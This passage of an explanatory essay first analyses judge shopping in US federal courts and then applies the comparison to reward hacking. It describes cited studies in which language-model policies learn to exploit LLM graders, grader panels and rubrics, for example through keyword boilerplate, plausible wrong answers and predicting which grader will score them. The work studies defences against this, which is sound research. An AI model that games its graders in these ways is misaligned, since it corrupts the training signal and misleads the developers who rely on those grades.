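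Courts may keep their single-judge divisions for other civil cases, but the guidance encourages them to avoid any system that makes a particular judge likely to get a civil case, including a patent case. A court can assign all its civil cases, or only certain types, among judges across the district, or it can have the judge in a single-judge division share cases with judges elsewhere. The guidance does not cover criminal cases or bankruptcies, which the committee was still studying, so it does not address panels like the one in Houston.

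The committee also anticipated that a plaintiff could evade the rule by first asking for an order that protects only itself, getting the judge it wants, and then amending the complaint to ask for a nationwide order. If the plaintiff amends within 30 days, or before the case has gone far, the guidance suggests that the judge send the case back to the clerk for random reassignment across the district. A plaintiff who waits longer and wins an early ruling in the meantime might still keep the judge.

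The policy's wording would have covered only some of the recent Texas cases. The Justice Department's suit over in-state tuition sought to stop Texas from enforcing a state law, and Texas's suit over shelved deportation cases sought to annul a federal rule, so both would have been randomly assigned across the district. But the department's petition against Rhode Island Hospital sought one hospital's records, and the FTC's suit accuses one association of making misleading claims. Neither seeks an order blocking or requiring enforcement of a law across a state or the country. A court could follow the policy fully and still give such cases to the only judge in a division.

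### Why a court can refuse

Congress lets each district court divide its own work, so the Conference could only tell courts what they "should" do. After Republican senators objected to the policy, a spokesperson for the judiciary's administrative office said it should not be viewed as "impairing a court's authority or discretion", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary Issues Guidance to Courts on New Judge Shopping Policy* (2024).

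Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic majority leader, asked the Northern District of Texas to adopt the policy. Its judges met on March 27, 2024. Two days later David Godbey, then chief judge, replied that they had agreed not to change their assignment system for now, CNN (2024) reported. According to Daily Journal's *Texas judges reject US Courts' anti-judge-shopping guidelines* (2024), he cited the statute that gives chief judges responsibility for assigning cases. KERA News reported in September 2026 that the court still assigned cases by division.

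It is unclear whether anyone could have overruled the Texas judges. Each of the country's regional circuits has a judicial council, a group of judges who oversee its courts. The statute on assignment requires the council to step in if a district's judges are "unable to agree" on rules. Blackman, a law professor, thinks the council may act only in that situation, and the Texas judges had agreed to keep their old system. But the Conference's guidance also cites a broader statute, which requires each council to make all orders needed for the effective administration of justice. A council could rely on that statute to impose district-wide random assignment, though the district's judges could reasonably argue that the more specific statute controls.

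The federal court in Massachusetts adopted a version of the policy in February 2025, for suits that seek to bar or require nationwide enforcement of a federal law. CBS News reports that the court's Springfield and Worcester divisions had one judge each, appointed by Barack Obama and Joe Biden respectively. The order therefore prevented opponents of the Trump administration from choosing one of those judges by filing such a suit in that judge's division.

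Other courts drew judges from a wider pool before 2024. In *Submission of a Proposal to Adopt a Rule to Increase the Randomness*, a joint request with the Brennan Center, Shanor (2023) cites the Northern District of New York and the Western District of Missouri, two large districts with many divisions that assign all cases at random among all their judges. Maine does this when the state is a party, and northern California does it for patent cases and securities class actions.

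A voluntary rule will probably have the least effect where judge shopping is most common. Judges who see nothing wrong with the practice have no reason to change, and those who dislike it may already have limited it. Counting how many of the 94 districts follow the policy would overstate its effect, because a few divisions in Texas attract so many of the suits it was meant to cover.

### The objections

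O'Connor praised the judges and lawyers who "pushed back" against the policy. In remarks quoted in Anchorage Daily News' *One judge, one courthouse* (2024), he said they had prevented "heavier access-to-justice burdens" on people based solely on where they live. In a floor speech published by Vote Smart, a senator from Texas gave the example of a woman in Fort Worth who might have to travel to Lubbock to challenge the state's abortion laws in court.

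However, a district-wide draw doesn't have to move the hearing, because the judge can travel to Fort Worth or the lawyers can argue by video. Suits to block a law are also usually decided on written legal arguments, with fewer local witnesses than a road accident case. The woman in Fort Worth might even welcome the draw, since two judges hear 90% of that division's civil cases.

The second objection is about who may decide how cases are assigned. In letters to chief judges, the Republican senators Mitch McConnell, John Cornyn and Thom Tillis wrote that "Judicial Conference policy is not legislation". The Texas Tribune's *With an eye on Amarillo courthouse, U.S. senators push to stop federal judge shopping* (2024) reports that they argued assignment is Congress's responsibility and that Congress has delegated it to the district courts. They were right that the policy doesn't bind anyone, as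 the judiciary's spokesperson conceded. But that doesn't give a court a reason to reject the policy, and Godbey didn't defend single-judge divisions themselves in his short letter.

Critics also complained that the Conference was concerned only with political suits. McConnell called the policy "half-baked guidance that does Washington Democrats' bidding". Others pointed out that the debate had begun with the 2021 letter about patent cases, which Tillis had signed, yet the new policy required nothing for those cases. Some patent lawyers welcomed the omission. Tom Melsheimer, a partner at Winston & Strawn in Dallas, told Bloomberg Tax that the Conference was wise to leave patent cases alone because many judges don't want them.

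There is little reason to treat the two kinds of case so differently. *Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* (2026) analyses them as a single phenomenon and argues that judges in Waco and Marshall, another small Texas city, give patent owners leverage in settlement talks. Restricting judge shopping in one district can also move it to another. After the 2022 order, patent owners who filed in Waco were no longer guaranteed Judge Albright. *Judge Shopping Is Destroying The Courts' Credibility. Judges Shrug, GOP Senators Cheer* (2024), an opinion piece in Talking Points Memo by scholars of patent litigation, described early signs that patent owners were returning to Marshall, in the neighbouring district. A single judge there had received about a quarter of the country's patent cases in the mid-2010s.

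McConnell has since made a more serious argument in *Single-Minded Criticism of Single-Judge Divisions* (2025), that one-judge divisions are indistinguishable from "one-party districts", where nearly all the judges lean the same way. The Volokh Conspiracy makes a similar point about California, whose attorney general can sue in San Francisco and expect a sympathetic judge even under random assignment. If this is right, assigning cases randomly across a district stops the method of judge shopping that conservatives use but not the one liberals use.

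### What plaintiffs have done since

Daniel Klerman and Alex Klerman studied suits that challenged the legality of immigration policies under Biden and Trump. They found that liberal and conservative plaintiffs both shopped for a forum, but only conservative plaintiffs shopped for a judge. Legal Theory Blog's *Klerman & Klerman on Forum Shopping and Judge Shopping* (2026) summarises their forthcoming paper.

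Liberals may judge shop less partly because they have few chances to do it. The Brennan Center notes that most single-judge divisions have a conservative judge. Springfield and Worcester were exceptions, but the federal court in Massachusetts closed them to challenges to nationwide policies within weeks of Trump's return to office. So the partisan difference that the Klermans found doesn't show that liberal plaintiffs would judge shop less than conservatives if they had a division like Wichita Falls with a liberal judge.

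The Klermans also conclude that neither the 2024 policy nor *Trump v. CASA*, the 2025 decision that restricted nationwide injunctions, seems to have curbed either kind of shopping. They describe the evidence as limited, and it is hard to interpret because the presidency changed hands ten months after the Conference announced its policy. Many of the people suing over immigration changed too, since conservatives had much less reason to challenge Trump's immigration policies than Biden's. A fall in judge shopping by conservative plaintiffs after January 2025 could therefore reflect the new president, and researchers would have fewer suits from which to measure whether the shopping had persisted.

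Texas's filings under Biden are at least consistent with the Klermans' conclusion. In March 2023, the Justice Department calculated that 64% of the state's suits were certain to go to a particular judge. By October 2024, Texas had sued the Biden administration more than fifty times, almost two-thirds of them in divisions where a single judge heard at least 95% of cases. Most of those suits were filed before the Conference's policy, so the share would have changed only slightly even if Texas had immediately stopped choosing its judges.

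The policy that has failed so far is one that courts could decline. The Northern District of Texas never tried a district-wide draw, so these results don't show that one would fail. If the district's eleven judges had shared such cases equally, a plaintiff would have had about a 9% chance of getting O'Connor wherever in the district it filed.

*CASA* was unlikely to end judge shopping, because a judge can still annul a federal regulation for everyone, as O'Connor did with the rule on deportation cases. An order that covers only the parties can also be valuable to a state, because it may protect everything the state government does.

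### One judge, one district or the whole country

To test McConnell's comparison of one-judge divisions with one-party districts, suppose a plaintiff wants to block a federal rule. Judges appointed by Republican presidents would block it 60% of the time on average, and those appointed by Democrats 20%. One Republican appointee in District A would block it 90% of the time.

District A has ten Republican appointees, including that judge, and one Democratic appointee, the same split that Talking Points Memo reported for northern Texas in 2024. District B has two Republican appointees and nine Democratic ones. Nationally, the split is even. The chance in District A is (10 × 60% + 1 × 20%) ÷ 11, or about 56%, and the other pools work the same way:

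| Who hears the case | Chance that the judge blocks the rule |
|---|---|
| The judge the plaintiff wants | 90% |
| A judge drawn from District A | 56% |
| A judge drawn from the whole country | 40% |
| A judge drawn from District B | 27% |

Choosing the judge gives the plaintiff a 50-point advantage over a national draw. A lottery in District A removes 34 of those points, so in this example a single-judge division is easy to tell from a one-party district. But the plaintiff keeps the remaining 16 points by filing in District A, and would do 29 points better there than in District B. If all the judges in District A thought like the plaintiff's favourite, the lottery would make no difference.

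Plaintiffs choose districts for their judges even when cases are assigned at random across the whole district. The Volokh Conspiracy describes conservatives who challenged New York's gun laws and COVID restrictions in Albany, where they had about an even chance of drawing a Republican appointee. Albany is in the Northern District of New York, one of the districts that Shanor praises for assigning cases at random among all their judges.

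The appointing president's party only roughly predicts how a pool of judges will rule. In *Are Trump Judges Different?*, Klerman (2026) examined challenges to the immigration policies of Trump's second administration. Trump's appointees to the lower courts were twice as likely to vote for the government as other Republican presidents' appointees, whose votes were statistically indistinguishable from those of Democratic appointees. Judges aged 55 or younger accounted for almost the whole difference, and Klerman suggests that the prospect of promotion may influence them. The government's odds could therefore differ greatly between two districts that have only Republican appointees.

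### Rules that would bind the courts

Shanor and the Brennan Center proposed a binding rule in 2023, before the Conference adopted its voluntary policy. Whenever a plaintiff sought an injunction or declaratory judgment that might reach beyond the district, the court would have to pick a judge at random from the whole district. Shanor argues that the federal courts can make such rules themselves under the Rules Enabling Act, after public comment. Under the proposed rule, plaintiffs in these cases could still have chosen the district, but they could not have been certain of drawing O'Connor or Kacsmaryk.

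In September 2024 O'Connor was still warning that a binding rule was coming, although the judiciary's rules committee planned only to keep monitoring the issue. Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Drops Push to Curb Judge Shopping After GOP Backlash* relies mostly on Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, for its account of what happened next. Roy had threatened to vote against a bill creating more trial judgeships unless the judiciary gave up on a rule. He said officials then assured him, though not in writing, that they did not intend to make one. The judiciary's administrative office declined to comment.

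The American Bar Association's *Resolution 521* (2023) proposed a weaker rule. In suits over state or federal laws, courts would draw a judge at random only if a party objected to the original assignment within a reasonable time. This would avoid a draw when no party minds the judge, but that includes friendly suits, in which both sides want the same outcome. In the tuition case, Texas and the Justice Department agreed on the outcome within hours, and neither would have objected to O'Connor. The resolution also lets outsiders who join a case object, but O'Connor annulled the deportation rule less than five hours after Texas sued, which left outsiders little time to join.

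Congress could settle the question by statute. Schumer introduced the *End Judge Shopping Act* (2024) in the U.S. Senate a month after the Conference's announcement. The bill would have required random assignment within a district for certain cases. McConnell's rival bill, introduced the same week, would have limited injunctions to the parties or to the judge's own territory, and exposed lawyers to sanctions if a disciplinary body of judges found that they had shopped for a judge.

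McConnell's bill would still have let plaintiffs choose their judge, but it would have reduced what they gain from a friendly one. *CASA* has since done much of this for injunctions, and the Klermans' tentative finding suggests that it isn't enough. The sanctions would also be hard to apply because judges would have to establish what the lawyers intended, which took almost three years in Alabama.

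In July 2026 Eric Schmitt, a Republican senator from Missouri, proposed a random-assignment bill called the BOASBERG Act. He named it after James Boasberg, a federal judge in Washington, D.C., whom he calls "the poster child for a rogue judge". According to his office's *Senator Schmitt Introduces the BOASBERG Act to Block Judicial Shopping* (2026), the bill would require district courts to assign civil cases randomly and appeals courts to form their panels the same way. Courts would have to publish their procedures, and a case would go to a new trial judge if the Supreme Court overturned the first judge's ruling.

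The bill's effect depends largely on which pool of judges a court must draw from. Schmitt's office says the aim is to stop any party, lawyer or judge from influencing which judge gets a case, and a strict reading would rule out single-judge divisions. But if a court could still draw within a division, Wichita Falls could comply by assigning cases to O'Connor, the only judge in its pool. *GOP Bill To Curb Judge Shopping May Have Limited Effect* (Bublé, 2026) reported that court observers did not expect the bill to make much difference. Policy Soup's tracking page, *S. 5148 (119th)* (2026), lists the bill as still in committee.

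### Three judges, or a national draw

Deborah Ross, a Democratic congresswoman, proposed sending suits seeking nationwide relief to three-judge panels, according to *Democrats unveil another bill taking aim at judge shopping tactics*, from her office. A single judge could then no longer block a national policy. How much this would reduce judge shopping depends on who picks the panel.

Under the existing law on three-judge courts, the judge who first receives the case normally stays on the panel, and the circuit's chief judge picks the other two. In the example above, suppose the plaintiff's favourite judge stays and the other two come at random from the rest of District A. The plaintiff has then in effect chosen one of the three votes. If the judges vote independently, the plaintiff wins about 73% of the time, compared with 90% before the favourite alone and 56% in an ordinary district-wide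 draw.

A panel drawn entirely at random would remove that advantage, but plaintiffs would gain more from choosing the right district than they do with single judges. This is because a majority vote exaggerates whatever lean the pool of judges has. Three judges from District A would block the rule about 60% of the time, and three from District B about 18%, so the gap between the districts would grow from 29 percentage points to more than 40.

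Plaintiffs can still choose their district unless judges are drawn from a wider pool. Bills introduced in 2023 would have sent suits against federal laws to the trial court in Washington, D.C., which assigns cases at random among all its judges. Every plaintiff would then face the same pool, but the party that had appointed most of its judges would have an advantage in every case. Republicans who call Boasberg a rogue judge would be unlikely to accept that. Another proposal, reported by Fox News, would draw panels of three judges by lot from around the country. The Klermans recommend nationwide random assignment for cases of national importance.

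In the example, a national draw gives the plaintiff a 40% chance wherever it files. The rules for a national draw would also need to specify which appeals court reviews the ruling. If a judge from Oregon hears a Texas case but the appeal still goes to the court that covers Texas, the plaintiff can still choose its appeals court by choosing where to file, which is a valuable advantage.

A national lottery would also have to handle several challenges to the same rule. Suppose five states sue separately, each draws its own judge, and each judge has a 40% chance of annulling the rule nationwide. The chance that at least one annuls it is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, even though no state chose its judge. To keep the chance at 40%, the courts would have to send all the challenges to one judge and prevent plaintiffs from dropping a case to get another draw.

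### When a random draw isn't random

A lottery removes choice only if the court runs it honestly and makes few exceptions. In 2015, Adam Chilton and Marin Levy compared the actual three-judge panels in the federal appeals courts with simulated random ones. They found evidence that some courts did not assign judges to panels at random, contrary to what scholars had long assumed. This doesn't prove that anyone was steering cases, because ordinary scheduling, such as fitting panels around judges' other commitments, can also make some combinations of judges more common than a lottery would.

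Outsiders can detect a biased draw only when there are many cases. If eleven judges have equal chances and the clerks assign 110 cases, each judge should get about ten. A particular judge would get 20 or more by luck in fewer than one in 200 such sets of 110 cases, so that result would justify an inquiry. A single important case provides no such evidence. Macfarlane describes the concerns that arose when the criminal case over Donald Trump's alleged retention of classified documents went to Judge Aileen Cannon, who had earlier presided over his suit to halt the review of documents the FBI had seized. A single draw with odds of one in eleven could plausibly be luck, so it could not show whether anyone had interfered.

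Publishing the assignment procedure helps more than studying the results. In its guidance, the Conference asks courts to publish their assignment practices in rules or orders, and Schmitt's bill would require publication. A court could go further by keeping a record of each draw for auditors to check, including which judges were in the pool and why any were left out.

### A fair draw between judges who disagree

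Even a perfectly honest lottery wouldn't make judges agree, as the gaps between asylum judges in the same court show.

A national draw for suits against federal policies would have the same limit. If 40% of judges would block a rule and 60% would uphold it, two judges drawn at random would disagree 48% of the time. Using three-judge panels would barely help, since a panel would block the rule 35% of the time and two panels would disagree 46% of the time. If only 10% of judges would block the rule, panels would help much more, cutting disagreement from 18% to about 5%. Panels therefore reduce the influence of a few outlying judges, but when the judiciary is closely divided, the result still depends heavily on the draw until a higher court decides the question.

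## Does drawing graders at random, or pooling them, protect training?

A developer can copy the courts' lottery by drawing a grader at random for each batch of answers. A plaintiff gets only one draw, or a few by refiling, so the outcome depends heavily on luck. Training involves thousands of draws, so the luck evens out and the policy learns what the pool of graders rewards on average. A lottery therefore protects against mistakes that only a few graders make, but not against mistakes that most of the pool shares.

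### What a lottery rewards

Suppose a developer has three graders, and the policy occasionally writes two kinds of wrong answer, pattern A and pattern B. Grader 1 accepts pattern A 90% of the time, and graders 2 and 3 never accept it. All three accept pattern B 60% of the time. The questions are hard, so only 20% of the policy's genuine attempts are right, and every grader accepts the right ones and rejects the rest.

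If grader 1 grades every answer, the policy gets the most reward by writing A. If the developer instead draws a grader at random for each group of answers, A's acceptance rate falls to (90% + 0% + 0%) ÷ 3 = 30%, while B's stays at 60%.

While both patterns are rare, the earlier formula gives average advantages of +1.75 for A and +1.0 for B under grader 1 alone. Under the lottery, A's advantage drops to +0.25 and B's stays at +1.0, so B spreads faster. Once B fills most groups, the graders accept about 60% of all answers, and A's 30% acceptance rate is below average. With the lottery, training exploits the error that all three graders share instead of grader 1's own error.

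The lottery still helps somewhat. If the policy could solve 70% of the questions, pattern A would beat genuine attempts under grader 1, but neither pattern would beat them under the lottery.

The lottery also changes each pattern's exposure, the measure Lyu and colleagues use to predict which error a policy will exploit first. If the policy writes each pattern ten times per step, grader 1 alone rewards A nine times and B six times. Under the lottery, A earns an average of three rewards per step and B still earns six. Lyu and colleagues used a single grader in each training run, so nobody has tested whether exposure also predicts the first exploited error for a pool of graders.

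### Averages, majorities and unanimity

Averaging the three graders' verdicts gives every answer the same expected reward as the lottery. It removes the luck of the draw but takes three times as many grader calls. Voting changes the rewards themselves, and its effect on B depends on whether the graders make their mistakes on the same answers:

| How the developer rewards an answer | Pattern A | Pattern B, independent mistakes | Pattern B, identical mistakes |
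|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 alone | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Random grader, or average of all three | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Majority vote | 0% | 65% | 60% |
| Unanimity | 0% | 22% | 60% |

Both voting rules eliminate A. If the graders' mistakes are independent, majority voting makes B slightly more rewarding, because each grader accepts B more often than not, while unanimity cuts B's reward almost to the 20% that genuine attempts earn. If all three graders instead accept the same 60% of B answers, the panel is no better against B than one grader. The policy may then learn what distinguishes the accepted B answers and write only those.

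Unanimity also rejects more good answers. If each grader independently accepts 90% of correct answers, a unanimous panel accepts only 73% of them.

A lottery gives much less protection if the policy can predict which grader will mark its answer. Suppose grader 1 always marks the medical questions, which make up a third of the total. The policy can learn to write A on medical questions and B on the others, and the graders will accept 70% of its answers, compared with 60% if it always writes B. To prevent this, the developer has to draw the grader independently of the question and keep any sign of which grader was drawn out of the policy's prompt.

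### Experiments with random grading

No published study appears to have tested directly whether a policy exploits randomly drawn graders less than it exploits a fixed grader. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues came close in *LASeR* (2024). They trained a Llama model with several reward models, using only one for each batch of prompts. Their method learns which reward model to use, and they compared it with simpler methods, including picking one at random, taking the reward models in turn and using the best one throughout.

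On general instructions, the policy trained with their method won 56% of comparisons against the policy trained on the best single reward model, and 71% against the policy trained on reward models in turn. Using reward models in turn therefore seems to have worked worse than keeping the best one, although these figures don't compare the two directly. The figures also measure the quality of the answers, not how often a reward model overrated them.

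The method is closer to judge shopping than to a random draw, because it favours reward models that lead to a low training loss, meaning the policy learned their preferences easily. Nguyen and colleagues treat low loss as a sign that a reward model's rankings are informative and consistent. But a reward model that simply ranked longer answers higher would also be consistent and easy to learn from.

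The closest test of random against fixed grading varies the criteria but keeps the same grader. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o mini checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. In some runs, they ignored a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step. All the answers to one prompt were scored on the same criteria, so their scores remained comparable.

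Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the policy's answers to separate questions. The results for the largest policy on scientific questions were:

| Criteria used in training | Best score | Average score, steps 400–600 | Fall from best score by step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 67.5 | 50.4 | 21.5 |
| Random 30% ignored | 69.4 | 56.8 | 18.0 |
| Random 50% ignored | 69.8 | 57.4 | 16.4 |

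Using random criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. On medical questions, the same policy gained only one or two points, and the smallest policy gained nothing from ignoring half the criteria. Stopping training at the best score, around step 200, would have helped more. At that point, even the policy trained on all the criteria scored about ten points higher than either of the others did late in training.

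Using all the criteria in effect averages them, and random subsets give the same average push over many steps. Yang and colleagues suggest, as an intuition rather than an established mechanism, that the benefit comes from the added noise, which is greatest for answers that score well because of a single criterion.

Similar criteria weaken the method, just as shared errors weaken a pool of graders. If three criteria reward the same shortcut and each has a 50% chance of being ignored, all three are ignored together only 12.5% of the time. When Yang and colleagues dropped similar criteria together, the stronger model's scores improved further. But one model still checked every criterion, so dropping criteria at random could not remove a mistake it made on all of them.

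Another simple option is to vary the grader's instructions. *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentTune, a software library that can draw the grading prompt at random for each call so that a policy can't adapt to one fixed prompt. Lyngkhoi and colleagues don't compare this with a fixed prompt in their training runs or legal case study. They intend the language-model grader mainly for evaluation, because calling it for every training answer would be slow.

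Whether rotating prompts helps probably depends on whether the grader's weakness comes from the prompt or the model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a grader that gave heavy weight to certain keywords. An automatic optimiser exploited this by starting every explanation with boilerplate full of those keywords. Rotating prompts might have removed the preference if the grading prompt had caused it, but would have made little difference if the model had the preference anyway.

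### Why shared errors survive pooling

Early research on pooling used very similar reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trained several reward models with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that pools worked better when their members had also been pretrained from different seeds. Both kinds of pool beat single reward models, but neither eliminated exploitation, because all the members made similar errors.

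Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why. Suppose each grader's error is the sum of a part that all the graders share and an independent part of its own. With J graders, the variance of the pool's average error is:

variance of average error = V_shared + V_own ÷ J

Adding graders reduces only the second term, the error that graders don't share. In the earlier best-of-ten example, where quality and error both had a variance of 1, the real gain with one grader was 1.09. If graders share half of the error variance, averaging five of them raises the gain to 1.22, and averaging infinitely many raises it only to 1.26. With no shared error, five graders would achieve 1.40. In one test by Afrin and Shihab, averaging four graders reduced the error variance only about as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones would have.

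Disagreement between graders doesn't reveal the error they share either. If three graders all give an answer 80 points, it may deserve 80 or 60, and only outside information, such as a held-out check, can show which.

Afrin and Shihab also compared several ways of combining five graders' scores. A small policy wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems, and each method picked one answer per problem. The pick was correct for 10.0% of problems when the scores were averaged, 10.8% when the lowest of the five scores was used, and 7.5% with the best single grader. A perfect grader would have reached about 37%. The differences between the methods were too small to rule out chance, but five graders reliably beat single graders on average, by 2.8 percentage points.

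Pooling can look much more effective when nobody has optimised the answers against the graders. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to find the best of four answers to each of about 1,750 prompts. It was right 71.7% of the time when it scored each answer once, and 81.5% when they averaged eight scores for each.

Part of this gain came from breaking ties, which counted as mistakes and fell from 20.4% of prompts to 4.5%. Averaging eight scores from one grader removes its noise but not its consistent errors. The benchmark's answers were also fixed in advance, so the improvement doesn't show how accurate the averaged scores would remain once a policy was trained on them.

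Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a policy against a pool. They gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model school maths problems and rewarded each answer according to the probability that a grader without an answer key would say "Yes" when asked whether it was correct. When the policy served as its own grader, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as fast as with an answer key. But with much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the answers filled up with empty assurances that they must be correct.

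Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four models: the policy itself, a Llama model, a Mistral model and SmolLM3. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed, and most of the graders gave high rewards to the same kinds of bad answer.

Their pool gave sceptical graders considerable influence because they averaged the logarithms of the probabilities. If three graders gave "Yes" a probability of 90% and the fourth gave it 1%, the reward was the same as if all four had given it about 29%, whereas the ordinary average would be 68%. But one sceptical grader can't help if it eventually accepts the same bad answers as the others.

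### Wrong answers that convinced a whole panel

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested whether a unanimous panel would do better. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each training question and then judged them without an answer key. Training then made the model favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. After two rounds of self-play, Zhou tested the trained model on 1,319 school maths problems, with an answer key as the held-out check.

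Zhou deliberately weakened the policy by restricting its written reasoning. Before training, the grader accepted 72% of the policy's answers, and 21% were correct. After training, the grader accepted 94%, but only 20% were correct. When Zhou instead rewarded the policy for matching the answer key, the grader's acceptance rate was not inflated and accuracy rose by about three percentage points. The grader's verdicts, not the training method itself, therefore caused the inflation.

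The new wrong answers also fooled graders that had taken no part in training. In one of the three runs, the graders accepted these shares of the policy's wrong answers:

| Grader | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Unanimous panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 44% | 55% |

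The panel was barely stricter than Llama alone. It accepted 55% of wrong answers and only about 64% of correct ones, so its approval was weak evidence that an answer was right. If the three graders had made their mistakes independently, all three would have accepted about 497 of the wrong answers, but they accepted 581. The table shows the run most favourable to the panel. Over all three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after self-play.

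Training against the panel made the panel a less reliable grader. On a smaller set of 128 problems, the share of wrong answers that all three graders accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. The policy's true accuracy did not change.

Training against Llama alone also left the acceptance rate 40 percentage points above true accuracy. The gap was 61 points on the same 128 problems when Qwen judged its own answers, so a different grader can reduce the gap without eliminating it.

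These gaps were large partly because the policy was weak. The acceptance rate can't exceed 100%, so the gap can be at most 100% minus the policy's accuracy. When Zhou let the policy reason normally, it started at 84% accuracy, and the gap after self-play was only about nine points. The grader still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but there were far fewer of them.

The effect also varies between runs. With Gemma 3 12B as both policy and grader, three of five runs inflated the acceptance rate. Answers from the inflated runs that Zhou rechecked also fooled another Qwen grader, so their success did not depend on a quirk of Gemma alone.

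### Why changing the voting rule didn't help

Zhou also proves that, under certain assumptions, every monotone voting rule has this problem. A rule is monotone if an extra vote to accept can never cause the panel to reject. Majority voting and unanimity are both monotone.

The proof assumes that all the graders respond to a common signal, which Zhou calls plausibility. The more plausible a wrong answer looks, the more likely each grader is to accept it. At any given level of plausibility, the graders err independently.

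Suppose training makes a wrong answer more plausible. Some graders may then switch from rejecting it to accepting it, but none has a reason to switch the other way. Under a monotone rule, extra votes to accept can't turn an acceptance into a rejection, so the panel's chance of accepting the answer stays the same or rises.

An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each of three graders accepts 90% of these and 30% of the others. Each grader then accepts 60% overall, as with pattern B. If training makes every wrong answer plausible, the acceptance rates change as follows:

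| Rule | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One grader | 60% | 90% |
| Majority of three | 59% | 97% |
| Unanimity of three | 38% | 73% |

Requiring all graders to agree works best, but this rule already accepts 38% before training, well above the 22% expected if the graders' mistakes were independent. The graders often accept the same answers because they respond to the same signal. After training, majority voting is worse than using one grader.

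The proof depends on the assumption of a common signal, which Pattern A doesn't fit because what appeals to grader 1 doesn't appeal to the others. If one grader judged style and another ran the code, an answer could become more attractive to the first without becoming more acceptable to the second. The proof also doesn't show how high the panel's acceptance rate will go. If one grader never accepts more than 10% of wrong answers, however plausible they look, a panel that must be unanimous won't accept more than 10% of them.

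Zhou's three graders tended to accept the same wrong answers, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.38. This supports the idea of a shared weakness, but the correlations are too moderate to show that a single signal explains all their mistakes. The experiment in which the policy trained against the panel is stronger evidence, because it shows that the policy could find answers that all three accepted.

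### Making the grader answer first

Zhou found that the order in which the grader worked mattered more than the number of graders. When instructed to solve the problem itself before judging, Qwen3-4B still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and to accept only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the grader could see the policy's answer the whole time.

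The same change worked for a Llama grader, whose false-positive rate fell to 3.5%. For Qwen, hiding the policy's answer until the grader had solved the problem worked about as well as showing it from the start. On the full set of problems, this version accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

If the grader reaches its own answer independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. This gives a limit:

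false-positive rate ≤ 1 − grader's own accuracy

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems, so its false-positive rate should have been at most 7%. The 71.9% rate under the weaker instruction shows that the policy's answer influenced the solution the grader was supposed to reach independently.

The remedy also prevented exploitation in training. Zhou repeated self-play with a grader that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and the grader accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. However, the policy's accuracy in solving problems hardly changed.

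The grader in this experiment could solve 93% of the problems. The policy started from the same model, but Zhou's restrictions on reasoning had held it to about 20%. A developer wouldn't have such a grader when training a policy on problems that no available model can solve reliably. The method also needs answers that software can match exactly, so it doesn't yet work for essays or advice.

In Zhou's best-of-n experiment, a grader that couldn't solve the task was little help in picking working programs. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems. Each grader judged the programs without running them, and hidden tests measured whether they worked. When Qwen3-1.7B graded its own programs, choosing among the 16 instead of taking one at random raised the share that worked only from 27% to 29%. The gap between the grader's acceptance rate and the share that worked grew from 20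 to 59 percentage points.

Making the grader commit to its own solution first had opposite effects on small and large graders:

| Grader | Gap when judging directly | Gap when answering first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59 points | 64 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 38 points | 23 points |

The smaller grader's verdicts got worse when it compared the programs with its own solutions, because those solutions were mostly wrong. The larger grader improved, but a gap of 23 points remained. A 14-billion-parameter grader that answered first did no better.

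The grading prompt also made a large difference on the same set of programs. With a strict prompt, a Llama grader's acceptance rate for the chosen programs was 11 percentage points below the share that worked, while with a lenient prompt it was 72 points above. Rotating between such prompts would vary the grader's leniency a great deal without making it better at finding the bugs.

When no grader can solve the task reliably, a few known answers may help more than extra graders. Rentschler and Roberts gave their grader the correct answer for 10% of the training prompts, and the policy's accuracy no longer collapsed during long training. With known answers for only 1% of prompts, accuracy declined slightly. They suggest that these examples anchor the grader's standard of correctness.

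The size of the penalties may also have mattered, because a logarithmic reward has no lower limit. Suppose a trick raises the grader's probability of "Yes" from 90% to 95% on ordinary prompts, which adds 0.05 to the reward. If the grader has the right answer and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.1%, the reward falls by 6.8. A 1% chance of that drop lowers the reward by 0.07 on average, slightly more than the trick adds. The policy also has no information about which prompts come with a known answer, so it can't learn to use the trick only on the others.

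## Does it help to hide the judge?

Litigants can exploit a judge only if they know something about that judge. A court could therefore withhold who will decide the case, how that judge tends to rule, or what rule applies. Lawyers who don't know which judge will hear the case have to write for all of them, even if they have every judge's record, and knowing the judge's name helps little without knowing the judge's past rulings. Hiding the rule does the most harm, because it also keeps the rule from people who only want to obey it.

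### Judges named on the morning of the hearing

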